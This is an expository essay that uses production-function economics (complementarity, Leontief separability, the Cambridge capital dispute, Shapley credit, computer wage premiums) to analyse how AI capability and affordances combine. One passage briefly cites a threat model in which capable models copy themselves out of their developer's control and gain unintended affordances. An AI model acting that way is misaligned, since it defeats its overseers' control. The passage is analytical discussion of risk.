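# Workers, tools and organisation in production economics, and what they suggest about AI capability and affordance

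## What do a production function, a capability and an affordance mean?

A production function is a rule that gives the output obtained from each combination of inputs. Economists use it to work out how much of what a farm, factory or country produces comes from its workers' skill, their tools and the way the work is organised. AI systems raise the same problem. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, does rather little by itself. The people who deploy it decide whether it can also run commands on a computer, reach the internet or spend money, and what it achieves depends on both the model and those decisions.

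A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with a command line, a network connection and a bank account. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) warns that safety training that works on a model's text may not carry over when the model can act. This raises the question of whether the danger lies in the model, in what people gave it, or in a combination of the two that can't be separated. According to *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and access to tools is one of several other factors that influence it.

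### Capability, affordance and harness

Capability means what the trained model itself contributes to performance, whatever tools and permissions it has. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin have proposed a test for it. As *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) restates the test, a system has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This wording doesn't specify what equipment the system has when it tries.

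Affordances are the tools, access, permissions and resources that the setting supplies. A web browser, a password and a budget for computing time are all affordances. A carpenter's skill with a saw is a capability, while the saw is an affordance. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for developers of general-purpose AI likewise lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance.

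A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, meaning a system that works through a task by taking actions and looking at the results. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) sets out how one such harness works. The software assembles the conversation so far and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a finished answer, the run ends. If it replies with a request for a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, compresses the conversation if it has grown too long, and goes round again. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for the name:

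- a loop of reasoning, action and observation
- an interface to tools
- active management of the text that the model sees
- at least one control that does not rely on the model's obedience

Some writers say "scaffold" or "scaffolding" instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools together with the code that connects them to the model. Others use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run and "harness" for what executes it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops that distinction because a harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold as it runs. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) writes "Agent = Model + Harness". The plus sign means that an agent consists of both parts, not that its performance is a sum.

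Harness and affordance partly overlap. A harness gives the model its tools, but a budget or a network permission usually comes from whoever owns the money and the computers. A harness also does work that gives the model no new access, such as choosing which old messages to drop. When an argument needs only two inputs, the model is one, and the harness and affordances together are the other.

The meaning of "capability" varies across this literature, so it helps to check which one a paper uses. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "capabilities" to mean the actions that a system can carry out with the tools it has, so giving the system a browser adds a capability. Under the definitions above, the browser adds an affordance and leaves capability unchanged.

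### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes terms for three kinds of capability, which differ in the affordances they assume. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it has now. Reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from its present position.

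A trained model in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but this capability is neither contextual nor reachable until somebody loads the model onto a computer. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web has six-digit addition as a reachable capability, because it can find an online calculator.

New affordances leave absolute capabilities unchanged and enlarge the other two sets. Sharkey and colleagues therefore call absolute capabilities and available affordances "orthogonal", and they want auditing to become stricter as either grows. They expect the two to be less independent for very capable models, which are more attractive to thieves and may be better at copying themselves out of their developer's control. Theft or self-copying would give a model affordances that nobody intended.

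Capability and affordance are harder to separate than the word "orthogonal" suggests. Sharkey and colleagues attribute capabilities to a *system*, which includes standing instructions and reference databases as well as the trained model. On their account, adding the manual for a piece of hacking software to the standing instructions changes the system's absolute capabilities. They also count a program that passes text between several models as an affordance, but treat the prompts inside that program as shaping capability. If capability belongs to the trained model alone, the instructions, databases, program and prompts all count as affordances.

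Another difficulty with "any hypothetical set" is that the set could include access to a much stronger model. A weak model that can forward questions would then have nearly all of the stronger model's capabilities in absolute terms. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats absolute capability as a ceiling, with affordances partly determining how close a system gets to it. This account is useful only if something limits which tools count.

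### The production function with two inputs

We can write output as y = F(c, a), where c is the ability of the worker or model and a is the tools and setting. The three Apollo terms then differ only in which values of a they cover: the present one, those the system can reach, or all of them.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. Two inputs are complements if each raises the marginal product of the other, which means the cross-derivative ∂²F/∂c∂a is positive. For example, a good saw adds more output when a good carpenter uses it. When the cross-derivative is negative, the tool helps the weaker worker more, as a spell-checker does.

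It is easy to misjudge which case one is in. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses a formula from Caosun and Aral for a worker with skill S who hands a share u of the work to an AI tool:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The term α is help that the tool gives everyone equally, βS is help that grows with the worker's skill, and γ gives delegation diminishing returns. One more unit of skill adds 1 − u + βu to output, which rises with u only if β is greater than 1. A positive β is therefore not enough to make the tool and skill complements. If β is below 1, heavier use of the tool narrows the gap in output between good and bad workers, because their skill counts for less on the work they hand over.

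The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another while output stays constant. As c and a vary with y held fixed, σ is the percentage change in the ratio a/c divided by the percentage change in the ratio of c's marginal product to a's. The inputs cannot replace each other when σ = 0, and they can replace each other at a fixed rate when σ = ∞.

Most applied work uses one of four forms. In the numbers below, ability is fixed at c = 10 and the two inputs have equal weight (α = β = ½, u = v = 1), so every form yields 10 when a = 10.

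| Form | Formula | σ | y at a = 20 | y at a = 1,000 | What it means for a worker and a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | y = αc + βa | ∞ | 15 | 505 | Each does its own share, and either can work without the other |
| Cobb-Douglas | y = c^α · a^β | 1 | 14.1 | 100 | Neither produces anything alone, and doubling the tools raises every worker's output by the same percentage |
| Fixed proportions | y = min(c/u, a/v) | 0 | 10 | 10 | One driver, one truck: a second truck adds nothing |
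| CES, ρ = −1 | y = (αc^ρ + βa^ρ)^(1/ρ) | ½ | 13.3 | 19.8 | Better tools help, up to a ceiling that the worker's ability sets |
| CES, ρ = 0.8 | same | 5 | 14.8 | 434 | Tools can take over most of the work |

CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. The ratio of marginal products in CES is (α/β)(a/c)^(1−ρ), so a 1% rise in a/c changes the ratio by (1 − ρ)%, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The other forms are special cases of CES, which is additive when ρ = 1, approaches Cobb-Douglas when ρ is near 0, and approaches fixed proportions when ρ is a very large negative number. The two values of ρ in the table, and the doubling from 10 to 20, come from *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which applies CES to technology and human skill.

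Doubling the tools barely separates the forms. Excluding fixed proportions, output ranges only from 13.3 to 15, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. With a hundred times the tools, the same forms give outputs from about 20 to 505. If σ = ½, the worker's output can never exceed 20, however many tools are added. Removing the tools matters just as much for AI. At a = 0, output is zero in every form with σ of 1 or less, but it is still 4.2 when σ = 5. Whether withholding tools makes a model safe therefore depends partly on σ, which a small experiment near the starting point may not reveal.

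Economists also use "complements" in a second sense, for inputs with σ below 1. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses this sense when it models human cognitive work and AI with a CES form. The exponent is negative when AI is a tool that people use, and positive once AI can replace them. The row with σ = 5 describes complements only in the first sense, that of marginal products, which applies to every row in the table with σ strictly between zero and infinity.

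### Complementarity depends on the scale of measurement

In the simple product y = c × a, c is a worker's ability, a is the worker's tools and y is output. This is a Cobb-Douglas function with both exponents equal to 1. One worker has c = 1, another has c = 10, and both start with a = 1. Doubling a raises the first worker's output from 1 to 2 and the second's from 10 to 20. The second worker gains 10 units and the first gains 1, so tools and ability look like strong complements.

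The complementarity disappears when we measure the same outputs in logarithms, even though the workers and tools haven't changed. Since ln y = ln c + ln a, the doubling adds ln 2, about 0.69, to each worker's log output.

The additive form, y = c + a, shows the reverse. Raising a from 1 to 2 adds one unit of output for every worker, so ability and tools do not interact. In logarithms, the same step adds 0.41 for the worker with c = 1 and 0.09 for the worker with c = 10, so ability and tools now look like substitutes.

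There is a good reason to measure wheat in tonnes, because the amount of wheat is what matters to the people who eat it. There is no equally good reason to measure an AI system by the percentage of test tasks it solves. A rise from 50% to 60% is larger in percentage points than a rise from 90% to 99%, but the first removes a fifth of the failures and the second removes nine tenths. Whether a tool "helps stronger models more" can therefore depend on the scale, which anyone reporting such a result has chosen, knowingly or not.

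Some findings hold under any rescaling of output that keeps the order of results. If a tool helps weak workers and hurts strong ones, it will still do so after such a rescaling. The elasticity of substitution, σ, also stays the same, because rescaling output multiplies both marginal products by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Changing the units of c or a doesn't affect σ either, because σ compares percentage changes. But a nonlinear rescaling of an input, such as replacing ability with its square, can change σ, and c has no known natural scale.

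### Three meanings of "one joint quantity"

Someone who calls capability and affordance one joint quantity may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that output needs both inputs. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) gives two ways of combining a worker's skill s with AI assistance a. With √(sa), their joint contribution is zero if either one is zero, whereas with s + a the other still contributes.

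The next claim is that a single index can summarise the inputs, so that anyone who knows the index doesn't need to know c and a. With one kind of output this is trivially true, because y itself can be the index. The claim has content only when there are other inputs or several kinds of task, because the same index must then work for all of them. Economists have an exact test for when such an index exists.

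The last claim is that we cannot write the result, on any scale, as a part due to c plus a part due to a.

These claims are logically independent, and three examples are enough to show it. In each, one claim holds and the other two fail.

- **Only the need for both.** Suppose that finding a new software flaw yields c²a and that exploiting a known flaw on many computers yields ca². Both tasks need both inputs. A system with c = 2 and a = 1 scores 4 and 2, and a system with c = 1 and a = 2 scores 2 and 4, so no single index ranks the two systems correctly for both tasks. Credit still divides in logarithms, as 2 ln c plus ln a for the first task.
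- **Only the index.** *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) multiplies a model's raw capability by a factor for its tools, memory and reasoning steps, and raises the product to the power 0.4 before combining it with labour and the firm's own know-how. Doubling that product raises output by 32%, whether the gain came from a better model or from better engineering around it. Yet the factor equals 1 with no engineering at all, so the bare model still produces something, and in logarithms the credit divides.
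- **Only the indivisible credit.** Let one task yield 2c + a + min(c, a) and another c + 2a + min(c, a). Either input alone produces something, and the two systems from the first example again swap places between the tasks. But the min term belongs to the pairing. It makes the rate at which tools replace ability jump wherever c equals a, and no sum of separate parts, on any scale, has a jump that moves about like that.

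The independence has one limit, which is that needing both inputs does rule out a division if the shares of credit must add up in units of output. With y = c × a, removing either the worker or the tools reduces output to zero, so the whole output could be credited equally well to either.

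## When can two inputs be replaced by one number, and when can credit be divided?

A single index of ability and tools is only useful if it stays valid while other things change. Let x be one of those other things, such as the hours available, the size of a computing budget or the task itself. Output is then y = F(c, a, x), where c is still the ability of the worker or model and a is still the tools and setting. The index exists if we can write

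F(c, a, x) = G(φ(c, a), x)

Here φ (phi) is a rule that combines c and a into one number, the index, and G is a rule that turns the index and x into output. Output must rise with the index. The key restriction is that φ does not depend on x. If it did, every task or budget would need its own index, and users would have to recalculate it from c and a each time.

### The test of separability

A single index φ can replace c and a exactly when the marginal rate of substitution between them does not depend on x, as Leontief showed in *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships* (1947). Economists call this condition weak separability. If a worker loses a little ability, the rate is the extra equipment she needs, per unit of ability lost, to keep her output unchanged. It equals c's marginal product divided by a's.

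One half of the proof is a short application of the chain rule. If F = G(φ(c, a), x), then c's marginal product is ∂G/∂φ times ∂φ/∂c, and a's is ∂G/∂φ times ∂φ/∂a. Only ∂G/∂φ depends on x, and it cancels in the ratio of the two marginal products, so the ratio does not depend on x.

The other half can be shown on a graph with c on one axis and a on the other. For a fixed x, each line joins all the points that give the same output, and its slope is the rate at which c and a trade off. If x doesn't affect the slopes, every x gives the same set of lines, and only the outputs they represent differ. Numbering the lines from lowest to highest output gives φ.

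*The Measurement of Capital Aggregates* (Brown 1980) gives an example in which the inputs to merge are two kinds of machine and x is labour. With 10 units of labour, three machines of the first kind and one of the second make 100 units of output, and so do two of the first and three of the second. With 20 units of labour, each combination makes 200. The extra labour raises output without changing how many machines of one kind can replace one of the other, so the condition holds.

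Even in a formula as simple as F = c + ax, c and a cannot be replaced by one number. Suppose a program runs unattended for x hours while its owner does her own work, where c is her ability and a is the quality of the program. A unit of ability is worth one unit of program quality when x is 1, but only a tenth of a unit when x is 10. If one person has more ability and another has a better program, which of them is better equipped depends on how long the program runs.

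The MIT economist Robert Solow brought Leontief's condition into the theory of capital in 1955. He doubted that it would often hold, even roughly. Brick and wooden buildings meet it, but they are nearly the same good. Bulldozers and trucks probably don't meet it, because the number of trucks that can replace a bulldozer depends on how many people are there to dig and drive.

Solow described one case in which two inputs can be replaced by one number. A factory combines labour with electricity from two kinds of generator. Its output depends on the generators only through the electricity they supply, so generating capacity is a proper index of them.

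The same reasoning suggests when a single index might replace a model and its tools. Suppose a model and its programming tools jointly produce working code, and everything that happens afterwards depends only on that code. An index of code-writing power would then be enough. It would not be enough if one of the tools also affected the result separately, as permission to install the code on a customer's machines would.

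### Why a single task can't settle the matter

If there is only one task and nothing else varies, output itself can serve as the index, so the test needs a second task or setting. For example, two systems might each attempt two tasks, with output y₁ = c^0.5 · a^0.5 on the first and y₂ = c^0.8 · a^0.2 on the second.

| System | c | a | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, few tools | 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.03 |
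| Weak model, many tools | 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.32 |

The systems tie on the first task, so an index that works for it must give them the same number. If the same index also worked for the second task, they would tie there too, but the strong model scores more than twice as high. So no single formula for combining c and a works for both tasks.

This is because the marginal rate of substitution is a/c on the first task and 4a/c on the second. Doubling the model's ability makes up for losing half of the tools on the first task and fifteen sixteenths of them on the second. The choice of task is the x in the formula, and it changes the rate.

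The index fails even though both tasks are Cobb-Douglas functions with constant returns and complementary inputs, which are about as well behaved as production functions can be. One index would still work if the tasks differed only in difficulty. For example, in a third task with output c^0.4 · a^0.1, the same percentage increase in either input raises output by less than in the second task, but c trades for a at the same rate of 4a/c, so one index covers both. Capability and affordance may therefore merge into one number within a family of similar tasks but not across families.

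When the index fails, we can at least tell the two inputs apart, because tasks differ in how they trade one off against the other. If we know the exponents, we can work out c and a from the two scores. A score of 2.00 on the first task fits any pair whose product is 4, but only c = 4 and a = 1 also gives the score of 3.03 on the second. If one index did cover every task, we could not recover the two inputs from any number of scores.

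When we don't know the formulas, we can still rule out a single index if two systems swap ranks, as in the earlier example of software flaws, and chance can't explain the swap. If the systems keep the same order, that doesn't show that a single index works, because they may be too few or too similar to reveal a conflict.

### Efficiency units and whole economies

The oldest index of this kind combines different workers into a single quantity of labour, measured in "efficiency units". A skilled worker might count as one and a half ordinary workers. This works if one and a half ordinary workers can replace the skilled one in every factory, with any machines and in any numbers. That assumption is reasonable for fast and slow fruit pickers but fails for surgeons and nurses.

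Some economists have regarded labour as the easy input to measure because it can be counted in hours. In reply, Felipe and McCombie (2024), in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"*, ask whether an hour of work by the economist Joan Robinson is as productive as an hour by Queen Elizabeth II or Britney Spears.

Efficiency units for tools have the same weakness. The formula in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* treats better engineering around a model as more of the same model. This assumption applies to every task the formula covers, and the two-task example shows how it can fail.

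Macroeconomists wanted to go further and write a country's whole output as one function of its total labour and total capital. This means merging different inputs within each firm, then merging firms that use different techniques. In 1948 André Nataf found that the second step requires each firm's output to be the sum of a part that depends only on its labour and a part that depends only on its capital. Labour and machines would then never raise each other's marginal product, but in most real workplaces they do.

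The economist Franklin Fisher argued from the 1960s onwards that Nataf's conditions were too strict. A production function gives the *most* output obtainable from the inputs, so Fisher assumed that labour moves to whichever firms use it best. Total output then depends on the total amount of labour and on the list of machines in each firm.

The resulting condition is milder but still very hard to meet. Under constant returns, the machines can be combined into a single total only if every firm has the same production function, apart from a constant that multiplies its capital. A firm with different equipment must behave exactly as though it had more or less of everyone else's equipment. In Brown's example, a classroom's sound system would have to count as three times its desks.

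Fisher also found that labour can be combined into one total only if firms do not specialise in the kinds of workers they employ, and output only if all firms make the same basket of goods. In *Aggregation in Production Functions*, Felipe and Fisher (2003) call the aggregation problems insurmountable.

Allowing approximations doesn't easily solve the problem either. Fisher accepted that technical differences need only be approximately of the permitted kind, but he thought some real differences were nothing like it.

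### The Cambridge dispute over capital

A more famous argument about merging inputs began with Joan Robinson, who taught at Cambridge in England. In a 1953–54 article, she complained that students learn to write output as a function of labour L and capital K without ever asking what units K is measured in. *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) traces the two decades of argument that followed, mostly between her colleagues and economists at MIT, in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

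Lathes, lorries and warehouses have no common physical unit, so statisticians add up their money values. A machine can be valued by what it cost to make or by what it will earn, and both values depend on the interest rate. The cost includes interest because making the machine took time, and the future earnings have to be discounted to find their present value. But the theory that Robinson attacked used the quantity of capital to explain the interest rate. *On the survival of a flawed theory of capital* (Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura, 2024) says that measuring capital requires something that cannot be determined until capital has been measured.

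Solow replied with the separability condition. Robinson thought he had missed the point, because she could not use an index of physical equipment to answer her questions about wages, profits and accumulation.

Paul Samuelson, Solow's colleague at MIT, later gave an example that supported her side. There are two ways to make a unit of champagne from labour, time and free grapes. In the first, 7 units of labour make brandy, which becomes champagne two periods after the labour is done. In the second, 2 units of labour make grape juice three periods before the champagne is ready, and 6 more units shake the wine in the last period. At interest rate r, the first method costs 7(1 + r)² and the second costs 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r), measured in wages.

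| Interest rate per period | Brandy method | Grape-juice method | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | Brandy |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | Grape juice |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | Equal |
| 200% | 63.00 | 72.00 | Brandy |

Here producers use the brandy method at interest rates above 100%, the grape juice method between 50% and 100%, and the brandy method again below 50%. Economists call this reswitching. If one method simply used more capital than the other, producers would adopt it as the interest rate fell and then stay with it. We therefore cannot rank the two methods by how much capital they use, even though we know every physical detail of both.

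Samuelson conceded in 1966 that the simple theory of capital could not be universally valid. It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. Bertram Schefold has used data on what industries buy from one another to argue that reswitching is rare, but Fabio Petri doubts that such data can settle a dispute about physical quantities.

The two sides also disagreed about whether capital is a special case. Luigi Pasinetti, on the English side, held that a sum of money values is a different kind of thing from hours of labour or acres of land. Fisher held that labour and output have the same aggregation problem as capital. Fisher's view applies better to AI, because nobody is trying to deduce the interest rate from an AI system's budget. But a weaker form of Robinson's complaint applies to anyone who measures affordances in dollars. The same budget buys twice as much computing when the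 price halves, and some affordances, such as a password to a hospital's records, may have no price.

Fisher's point also counts against representing capability and affordance by one number each. Affordance, a, already combines tools, access, permissions and money, and capability, c, combines skill at mathematics with skill at persuasion. Each needs its own index, and each index has to pass the same test, so two numbers may still be too few.

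In a 2009 study described by Felipe and McCombie, Daniel Wilson tested whether a single number could stand for all of a firm's capital. This requires different capital goods to be perfect substitutes, and Wilson strongly rejected that condition. High-tech equipment tended to substitute for other high-tech equipment and to complement low-tech equipment. Software was especially labour-saving, while trucks and general-purpose machinery raised what labour could do. We should not assume, without testing, that a single number can stand for an AI's tools, such as browsers and bank accounts.

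### Statistical tests, and what a good fit is worth

To test separability on data, economists need a formula that allows inputs not to be separable. Cobb-Douglas doesn't, because with c^α · a^β · x^γ the trade-off between c and a is (α/β)(a/c) whatever x is. Fitting that formula to data therefore assumes that c and a can be combined into one index.

The translog function, which economists introduced in the early 1970s, adds squares and products of logarithms to Cobb-Douglas:

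ln y = constant + α ln c + β ln a + γ ln x + δ(ln c)(ln x) + ε(ln a)(ln x) + the remaining squares and products

The terms with δ and ε let x change the value of ability and tools by different amounts. With units chosen so that all the logarithms are zero at the average observation, separability at that point requires δ/α = ε/β. This means that a rise in x must change the percentage gains from c and from a in the same proportion. To test this, the researcher estimates the coefficients and checks whether the two ratios differ by more than would be expected by chance.

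In *The Internal Structure of Functional Relationships*, Berndt and Christensen (1973) linked separability to elasticities of substitution. Leaving aside extreme cases, two inputs can share an index only if any given input outside the group is equally easy to substitute for each of them. If extra computing time can replace a model's ability but not its network access, for example, it makes ability less valuable relative to access, so the two cannot share an index.

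Berndt and Christensen's *The translog function and the substitution of equipment, structures, and labor* (1973) applied the translog to American manufacturing from 1929 to 1968. In that model, equipment and buildings can be combined into a single index of capital only if labour can replace each of them equally easily.

The result of such a test can depend on the formula. Economists who fitted the translog to one set of American manufacturing data rejected the separation of capital, labour and energy from materials at the 1% level. Others fitted a more flexible formula to the same data and accepted the separation at the 10% level. These researchers were also limited to the combinations of inputs in the historical data. Someone testing AI systems can choose the combinations by running each model with each set of tools on each task.

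Solow never claimed that the conditions for an aggregate production function held. He defended the function as a parable or a device for handling data, "to be used so long as it gives good empirical results". Fisher tested this defence by simulating economies whose firms violated the aggregation conditions and fitting one Cobb-Douglas function to the totals. The function predicted wages well whenever labour's share of income stayed roughly constant, even though no true aggregate function existed. After similar simulations, Fisher, Solow and James Kearl advised economists to keep using aggregate functions, but "gingerly". Brown objects that economists would then need a catalogue of the cases in which these functions work.

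A good fit may also follow from an accounting identity. Value added is by definition wages plus profits, V = wL + rK, where w is the wage and r the rate of profit. Suppose wages always make up 75% of V. Then the growth rate of V is 0.75 times the sum of the growth rates of w and L, plus 0.25 times the sum of those of r and K. If w and r follow smooth trends, this looks just like a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.75 and 0.25, even though we have assumed nothing about production.

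Felipe and McCombie report simulations that support this. Estimates from physical quantities recovered the true elasticities, while estimates from money values moved towards the shares of income. They say that Solow rejected the argument. Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura think that aggregate capital has remained in use because economists tacitly judge theories by their predictions, and they consider this a weak foundation.

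The two tasks from earlier show when the defence holds and when it fails. Suppose developers always give better models better tools, so that c = a in every system anyone has tested. Both tasks then yield exactly c, and a single index fits every observation. Now take a system with c = a = 4 and reduce its tools to 1. Its score on the first task falls from 4 to 2. The index would predict a score of 2 on the second task as well, but the actual score is 3.03.

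An index like this is fine for forecasting the next system built in the usual way. It is a poor guide to the effect of changing the tools without changing the model, which is what restricting an AI system's access does.

### When marginal products add up

Dividing credit is a different problem from building an index. In the late nineteenth century, the American economist John Bates Clark argued that under free competition, everyone who contributes to production receives the value of what they produce. This is possible only if the values of the separate contributions add up to the value of the total output.

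Suppose each unit of ability earns its marginal product, and so does each unit of tools. The total bill is

c · ∂F/∂c + a · ∂F/∂a

By Euler's theorem, this bill equals output exactly when production has constant returns to scale, meaning that multiplying both inputs by any number t multiplies output by t. Constant returns are enough because differentiating both sides of F(tc, ta) = t · F(c, a) with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives the bill on the left and output on the right.

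Both tasks have constant returns, so the theorem applies. With ability c = 4 and tools a = 1, the marginal products on the first task are 0.25 for ability and 1 for tools. Multiplying each input by its marginal product and adding the results gives 4 × 0.25 + 1 × 1 = 2, which is the whole output, with half credited to each input. On the second task, ability gets four fifths of the credit and tools get one fifth.

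Without constant returns, crediting each input with its marginal product times its quantity no longer accounts for exactly the whole output. If y = c × a, doubling both inputs quadruples output, and the credits add up to twice the output. If y = c^0.3 × a^0.4, they add up to 70% of output, leaving 30% credited to neither input.

Early work on production functions assumed constant returns. Handsaker and Douglas (1937), in *The Theory of Marginal Productivity Tested by Data for Manufacturing*, say the original formula assumed that 1% more labour and 1% more capital together give 1% more product. Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas had used it in 1928 and found exponents of 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, close to each input's share of income. The bookkeeping argument predicts the same match, so this was weaker support for Clark than it looked.

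AI raises a further problem because nobody knows what doubling a model's ability means. Suppose a tester reports ability as s, where c = s². The first task's formula, c^0.5 · a^0.5, becomes s · a^0.5. The systems and their outputs are the same as before, but production no longer has constant returns in s and a, and crediting each input with its marginal product now adds up to 150% of output. Hours and acres don't have this problem, because two acres are twice as much land as one.

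Credit for small *changes* is easier to divide. If c and a each rise by 1% and y = c × a, output rises by 2.01%. One percentage point comes from each input, and only 0.01 comes from their rising together. Solow used this kind of calculation in 1957 to divide American growth since 1909 among labour, capital and technical progress. The method works less well for larger changes. If c and a both double from 1, output rises from 1 to 4. Doubling either input alone would have added 1, so the third unit of the gain comes from doubling both.

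### Removing an input, and the Shapley value

Many decisions about tools are all or nothing. For example, a worker might produce 10 units alone and 100 with a tool that produces nothing by itself. Removing the worker would reduce output by 100, and removing the tool would reduce it by 90. If we credited each with the loss from removing it, we would assign credit for 190 units when only 100 were produced.

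The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides credit between the worker and the tool so that their shares add up to the total increase in output from having both. Each share is the increase in output when that input is added, averaged over the two possible orders of adding them.

| Rule | Worker | Tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
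| Loss when removed | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Worker arrives first | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Tool arrives first | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley value (average of the two orders) | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that always satisfies four requirements:

- The shares add up to the total.
- A contributor that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing.
- Two contributors that add the same amount to every combination get the same share.
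- When two tasks are counted together, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares in the separate tasks.

We can get 55 and 45 directly from these requirements. We split the 100 units into 10 that the worker can produce alone and 90 that require both the worker and the tool. The tool adds nothing to the 10, so the worker gets all of them. The worker and the tool are equally necessary for the 90, so each gets 45.

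The requirement of equal treatment determines how the 90 is divided, and it is open to dispute. The worker may have trained for ten years while the tool cost five dollars, or the tool may have taken a lifetime to develop. The output figures give no reason to divide the 90 equally. Without that requirement, any division of the 90 is possible, so the worker's share could be anywhere from 10 to 100.

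The division of credit also depends on how we list the contributors. Suppose the tool has two parts, a handle and a blade, and neither is any use without the other. If we count them separately, there are three contributors, who can arrive in six orders. The worker adds 100 in the two orders where they arrive last and 10 in the other four, for an average of 40. Each part of the tool adds 90 in the two orders where it arrives last and nothing in the others, for an average of 30. The tool as a whole therefore gets 60, compared with 45 when we counted it as one contributor.

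Changing the scale on which output is measured also changes the shares. If we score output by its square root, the worker alone scores 3.16 and the pair scores 10, which raises the worker's Shapley share from 55% to 66%. Estimates of how much of an AI agent's score comes from the model and how much from the harness depend on choices like these.

All the rules for dividing credit agree when the inputs don't interact. If the worker makes 10 alone, the tool makes 90 alone and together they make 100, each rule credits the worker with 10 and the tool with 90. This is true whether the rule uses the output of each input alone, the loss when it is removed or its Shapley value. The division depends more on the rule as more of the output comes from the combination.

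Shares like 55 and 45 are therefore conventions. They can be good ones when people have to divide a bonus or a legal liability and need numbers that add up to the total, but no experiment on this worker and tool would show a loss of 45. Removing the tool reduces output from 100 to 10, a loss of 90, and removing the worker reduces it from 100 to 0, a loss of 100. Both losses are facts about interventions, and they need not add up to 100 because they come from different experiments.

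The intervention has to be specific, because the loss from removing a tool depends on what the worker would use instead. If the worker would pick up an older tool and make 40, removing the new one reduces output by 60. Someone deciding whether to withdraw a tool needs to know this loss, but not how to divide credit between worker and tool. The loss is hard to measure because it requires knowing what the same worker would produce without the tool, and employers seldom assign tools at random.

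## Does a better tool make the worker more productive, or do better workers get better tools?

When computers spread through American offices in the 1980s, the people who used them earned more than the people who didn't. In a 1993 article, the economist Alan Krueger found that the gap was 10 to 15% among workers with similar schooling, experience and other characteristics. If computers caused the gap, they had made their users much more productive within a few years. The spread of computers might also explain why educated workers' wages were rising faster than everyone else's, since educated workers were the most likely to use them. But employers may have bought the first computers for people who were already worth more to them.

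### Computers, pencils and chairs

*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1996) analysed West German surveys that asked workers which tools they used. The surveys, from 1979, 1985–86 and 1991–92, each covered just under 30,000 people. The wage premium for computer use was similar to the American one, rising from 11% in the first survey to 17% in the last. DiNardo and Pischke then ran the same calculation for other tools. Calculators brought a premium of 9 to 13%, telephones 12 to 14%, pens and pencils 11 to 13%, and sitting down about 10%.

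| Tool | Share of workers using it | Premium | Premium within an occupation | Premium with all office tools in one calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 35% | 17.1 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| Calculator | 44% | 12.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Telephone | 58% | 13.6 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Pen or pencil | 66% | 12.7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Sitting (1985–86) | 19% | 10.2 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Hammer or other hand tool | 31% | −9.2 | – | – |

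Except for sitting, the figures come from 1991–92. The premiums are differences in log wages multiplied by 100, which are close to percentages.

Pencils, telephones and chairs go with office jobs, which pay better, and hammers go with jobs that pay worse. Nobody thinks that giving a bricklayer a pencil would raise his pay by 13%. Computer use may likewise reflect the kind of worker or the kind of job. Comparing people within the same narrow occupation shrinks the premiums but doesn't remove them, even when the data distinguish more than 1,000 occupations. DiNardo and Pischke imagine a research assistant who is asked for the data on computers but pulls the data on pencils by mistake, an error that the wage results alone probably wouldn't reveal.

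Krueger had tried to rule this out by controlling for school grades, test scores and family background in a sample of young Americans, and the wage premium for computer use hardly changed. But the pencil premium in the German data also hardly changed when DiNardo and Pischke controlled for grades and the father's occupation, so grades evidently miss much of what employers pay for.

They also separated knowing how to use a computer from using one at work. In a competitive labour market, workers can charge extra only for something scarce. If anybody can operate a machine, employers needn't pay its operators more, however much it adds to output. So if computer skills really raise pay, they should raise it for everyone who has them, including people whose present job doesn't involve a computer. In 1979 about 16% of German workers had such skills, and nearly two thirds of those didn't use a computer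 at work. When both factors were estimated together, knowing how to use a computer was associated with 12% higher pay and using one with only 4%, and the 4% disappeared when workers were compared within the same occupation.

About one worker in ten knew about computers and earned more, but did a job without a computer. Employers would pay these workers extra only if they were better at those jobs. Knowing about computers in 1979 may have been a sign of initiative, and employers may have been paying for that initiative rather than for computer skills.

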